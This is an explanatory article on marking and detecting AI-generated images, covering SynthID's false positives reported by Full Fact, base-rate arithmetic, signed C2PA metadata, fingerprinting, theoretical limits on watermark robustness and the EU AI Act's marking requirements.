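Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. They train the decoder to withstand ordinary edits and some deliberate attacks. To hinder forgery, they make each mark depend on its picture, so a mark copied to another picture is unlikely to work. Google also keeps the decoder on its own servers, so nobody can test changes privately. The near-perfect detection rates in the table don't cover deliberate attacks, which aren't among the 30 edits tested.

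In April 2026, Google denied a claim that someone had reverse-engineered SynthID.

If anyone finds a serious weakness, Google can fix the decoder for everyone at once, but it can't change the marks in pictures that people have already published. A weakness in the encoder could therefore affect old pictures for years, and the decoder must keep recognising every version of the mark Google has used.

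### Full Fact's genuine photographs

By October 2026, Google had watermarked more than 180 billion images and videos, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Opens SynthID Detector To All*. That month, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* reports that the tool also recognises media from OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, which use SynthID too, and that Google plans to add Apple.

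A negative result from the SynthID detector doesn't show that a picture is genuine, because many generators don't use SynthID. Meta, for example, has its own watermark and detector, and Engadget mentions a Reuters report that Meta's detector sometimes failed to recognise the company's own output. A positive result can also be hard to interpret. The sample result in Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* reads "made or edited with Google AI", which covers both a wholly invented scene and a retouched photograph.

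Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, ran the public tool, which looks only for a planted mark, on pictures that British politicians had posted. The tool labelled five apparently genuine pictures as made or edited with Google AI, including pictures of an MP on a tram, an event in a church, and another MP's guide dog. In every case, the people responsible for the post said they had not used AI, or at least not knowingly. These results conflict with Engadget's reasoning that such a tool should produce no false positives.

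Full Fact calls these only likely false positives because it couldn't rule out that a phone or an app had made a small AI edit without the user's knowledge. The more detailed version of the tool for journalists didn't resolve this. For a picture of campaigners in a car park, it reported high confidence and highlighted the trees in the background. For the picture of the guide dog, it highlighted a patch of grass. An automatic edit could conceivably affect only the background, but it would be odd for one to affect a random patch of grass.

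On 15 October, Google released an update that added an "Unsure" verdict, which the tool then gave for all five pictures. But the tool later labelled another picture, taken at a care home and posted by the Sinn Féin MP Órfhlaith Begley, as made or edited with Google AI. Begley said the picture involved no AI.

Full Fact didn't try to measure how often false positives occur, and it doesn't say how many unmarked pictures it checked. Five errors among 50,000 such pictures would be unremarkable if the false-positive rate were 1 in 10,000, but five among 500 would be worrying. Full Fact still considers SynthID an invaluable tool after using it almost daily.

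### Why rare errors can make up half the flags

Google told Full Fact that checking pictures without prior suspicion makes false positives more likely. Safety filters that rarely receive a prohibited request have the same problem. Suppose 1 in 10,000 pictures is marked, and a detector finds 95 percent of marked pictures and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 unmarked ones. Out of a million pictures, it flags 95 of the 100 marked ones and about 100 of the 999,900 unmarked ones. About 51 percent of the flags (100 of 195) are wrong, even though the detector is wrong about only 105 pictures in a million.

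In general, if m is the share of pictures that are marked, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate,

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + dm]

The table keeps the same detector and changes only the pictures.

| Marked pictures | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 99 | 1% |
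| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 50 | 0.01% |

A fact-checker who tests only pictures that already look suspicious is closer to the bottom row, while someone who tests every picture a politician posts is closer to the top. With the 0.1 percent false-positive rate from Google's robustness test, the detector would wrongly flag ten times as many pictures, and about 91 percent of the flags in the top row would be wrong. The public detector's false-positive rate could be much lower, but Google says only that false positives are very rare.

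Google's point about prior suspicion is correct, but many people will use the detector on images they have no reason to suspect. Free Press Journal reports that the checks built into Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day. If most of the images checked were unmarked, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce up to 100 wrong flags a day. Some of the wrongly flagged photographs would show public figures, whose opponents would have a reason to share the result.

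A picture whose watermark barely reaches the detection threshold is more likely to be a false positive than one that matches almost perfectly. A plain yes or no hides this difference, but the "Unsure" verdict preserves some of it. Fact-checkers can also examine the original file, look at other photographs of the event, or call the photographer.

### Why the public detector limits checks

Google limits users to around 10 checks a day and requires them to log in, according to Engadget, which cites a statement Google reportedly made to Ars Technica. The limit exists because an attacker with unlimited checks could use a program to test many slightly different versions of a picture and learn which changes affect the verdict. Under the limit, one account gets about 3,650 checks a year, far fewer than automated searches often need.

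The limit makes such a search harder but doesn't rule it out, because an attacker can open more accounts. Withholding the exact score also helps, since an attacker could use it to see whether a change had moved the picture closer to the threshold. The "Unsure" verdict gives honest users a better answer, but it also gives an attacker slightly more information than a yes or no would.

The limit inconveniences people with good reasons to check many pictures, such as a newspaper that receives hundreds of photographs from a war zone. Google handles this partly by giving media professionals a separate tool. Publishing the decoder would let people check private pictures without uploading them to Google, but it would also remove any limit on testing.

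### What signed metadata proves

A C2PA record can list the program that made the picture, the time it was made, and any later edits. It also contains a hash, a number calculated from the file's contents that changes after almost any alteration to the picture. The operator signs the record with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

A simplified example shows how the two keys work together. Suppose the record reduces to the number 5, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The operator signs by raising 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, or a remainder of 14. The checker raises 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, or a remainder of 5. This matches the record, so the signature is valid. If someone edits the record so that it reduces to 6, the signature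 still gives 5 and the check fails. Real signatures use enormous numbers or different mathematics, so nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a reasonable time.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a private key signed the record, and that neither the record nor the picture has changed since. A certificate from a trusted authority links the key to a company. The signature doesn't prove that the record is true. A camera that signs its photographs would validly sign a photograph of a printed AI-made picture, and a dishonest company can sign a false statement about its own file.

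The absence of a signed record proves very little, because most older cameras never attached one and many websites discard metadata when they process an upload. Gowal and colleagues note that metadata is often lost by accident and is trivial to remove on purpose.

Signatures can't prevent stripping, which removes true information but leaves the viewer no worse off than with any unlabelled file. They are good at preventing false attribution, which gives the viewer a reason to believe something untrue, for example that OpenAI made a genuine photograph of a massacre. To forge that attribution, someone would need OpenAI's private key or a certificate that wrongly carries its name.

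Watermarks usually survive the processing that strips metadata, but detecting them is probabilistic, and Full Fact's cases suggest that a detector can report a watermark in a picture that has none. Metadata can record much more about a file's history. When the two agree, they are stronger evidence than either alone, so a viewer should be more cautious when only the watermark remains.

### Fingerprints and logs

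An operator can also recognise its own pictures without changing them, by fingerprinting. It computes an embedding of every picture it generates and stores the embeddings in a database. When somebody later submits a picture, the operator searches the database for a nearly identical embedding. Removing metadata doesn't affect the match, and moderate edits usually change the embedding only a little.

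Fingerprinting gets less reliable as the database grows. If two unrelated pictures match with a probability of one in a billion, the chance that a new photograph falsely matches at least one of N stored pictures is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^N

This is 0.1 percent with a million stored pictures and 63 percent with a billion. A stricter definition of a match lowers these figures but misses more edited pictures. Gowal and colleagues suggest storing fingerprints for a limited time, which also saves money.

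They also propose using fingerprints to catch forged watermarks, by accepting a mark only if the picture also matches a fingerprint stored by that operator. Adding a mark to an arbitrary photograph would then not be enough, because the photograph would have no match in the database. The same test could clear up accidental false positives. If Google had kept fingerprints of everything its models had made or edited, it could have checked the guide dog picture against them.

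A log records what the system produced, in the simplest case by storing an exact hash of each file. Exact hashes almost never match by chance, but recompressing a picture changes its hash completely. A log of exact hashes can therefore confirm an untouched original but is nearly useless for a copy from social media. Any log also requires the operator to keep information about its users' pictures, which is a privacy risk, and doesn't work for an open model that people run on their own computers.

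### Two limits on watermarks

Two theoretical results from 2023 show that, under certain assumptions, better engineering cannot make a watermark impossible to remove. Those assumptions don't cover every use of a watermark.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, define a strong watermark as one that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker can judge whether an output is still a good answer to the prompt, and can make changes that often preserve its quality and can eventually lead to almost any other good answer. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

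The proof relies on the detector's low false-positive rate. Suppose a billion good pictures fit a prompt, and the detector may wrongly flag at most 1 in 10,000 of them. At least 999.9 million must then pass as unmarked. An attacker who can get from the marked picture to a practically random good one will almost certainly end up with one that passes.

One reply to the impossibility result is that removing the watermark may produce a different picture, even if it fits the prompt equally well. This matters to someone who wants to keep one exact image, but not to someone who wants any convincing photograph of a flood. Making enough changes may also cost more than most people are willing to spend. The result still allows for weaker watermarks that survive only certain kinds of change, and these can identify the many pictures whose makers never try to hide anything. However, the attack is likely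 to become cheaper as AI models get better at the two abilities it needs, judging and editing pictures.

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, study a trade-off between evasion and spoofing. In their theorem, evasion means that the detector misses a marked picture, and spoofing means that it flags an unmarked one. They consider what happens when random disturbance partly hides the difference between marked and unmarked pictures. By the same reasoning as the total-variation bound on trace detectors, for any detector,

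evasion rate + spoofing rate ≥ 1 − TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the two groups after the disturbance. The fainter the watermark is relative to the disturbance, the smaller TV becomes. If TV falls to 0.3, the two error rates must add up to at least 70 percent. A detector that flags only 1 in 10,000 unmarked pictures would then miss almost 70 percent of the marked ones, and a detector that finds 95 percent of the marked ones would flag at least 65 percent of the unmarked ones.

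The theorem is most restrictive for faint watermarks, the kind that makers of commercial generators want. A stronger mark keeps TV higher but is more likely to be visible, and the researchers also report practical weaknesses in stronger marks. The disturbance can also damage the picture, so the bound matters only when the result is still usable. Fingerprints partly avoid this limit, because an altered picture may lose a faint mark and still look far more like its stored original than like any other picture.

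The two theorems give reason to doubt any operator that promises a watermark that is invisible, permanent and never wrong, but neither provides a removal rate for SynthID or any other product.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-made. The technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost and the state of the art. The law doesn't name a particular method.

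The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June, requires companies that sign it to mark images and video with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single mark currently meets all four requirements. Companies may add fingerprints or logs, but these aren't sufficient by themselves. A single mark is enough in a few cases, such as a closed physical product whose output can't leave it.

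Under the code, marks and their detectors must together withstand ordinary processing such as compression, cropping, rotation and screenshots, and even printing and scanning. Companies must also assess how well the marks resist deliberate copying, removal and modification. The code encourages limits on the number of detector checks, but fact-checkers, journalists and independent researchers must get free access with no limit on volume. Companies will need other ways to keep attackers from misusing that access.

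The code calls for low error rates on varied samples but sets no maximum. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own. Two companies could therefore both claim compliance with very different results after the same edits. The requirement applies to the marks as a set, so a robust watermark can make up for fragile metadata.

Trace detection is optional because the code's drafters judged it not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements. That judgment is consistent with the method's poor results on new generators and altered files.

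When a user uploads a marked file for editing, companies must also preserve its existing metadata where feasible, and they must prohibit users from deliberately removing it. For open models, stating this prohibition in the documentation is enough. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the press, interprets the code's optional provisions as encouraging publishers to put any richer information they want to add in C2PA records.

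The marking rules start on 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August, according to the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies don't have to mark output that was available before 2 August, according to the Commission's guide *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Unmarked pictures from earlier years will therefore stay in circulation.

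By 2 February 2027, companies that have signed the code must also make their watermark detectors work together, to help people who don't know which company's detector to try. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists the options: a common way to send a picture to the right detector, a publicly readable signpost in the picture that names the detector, a shared detector, or something comparable. Under the code, a signpost must not weaken the other watermarks or create new opportunities for misuse.

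Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's list (2026), updated on 18 November, has 103 signatories for the section on marking, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX. Nvidia and Kakao, which use SynthID, are not on it, and neither are Apple, Midjourney and xAI. The law still applies to companies that haven't signed if they offer generators in the EU. They have to show by other means that their marks meet the four requirements, and the Commission says they may face more requests for information.
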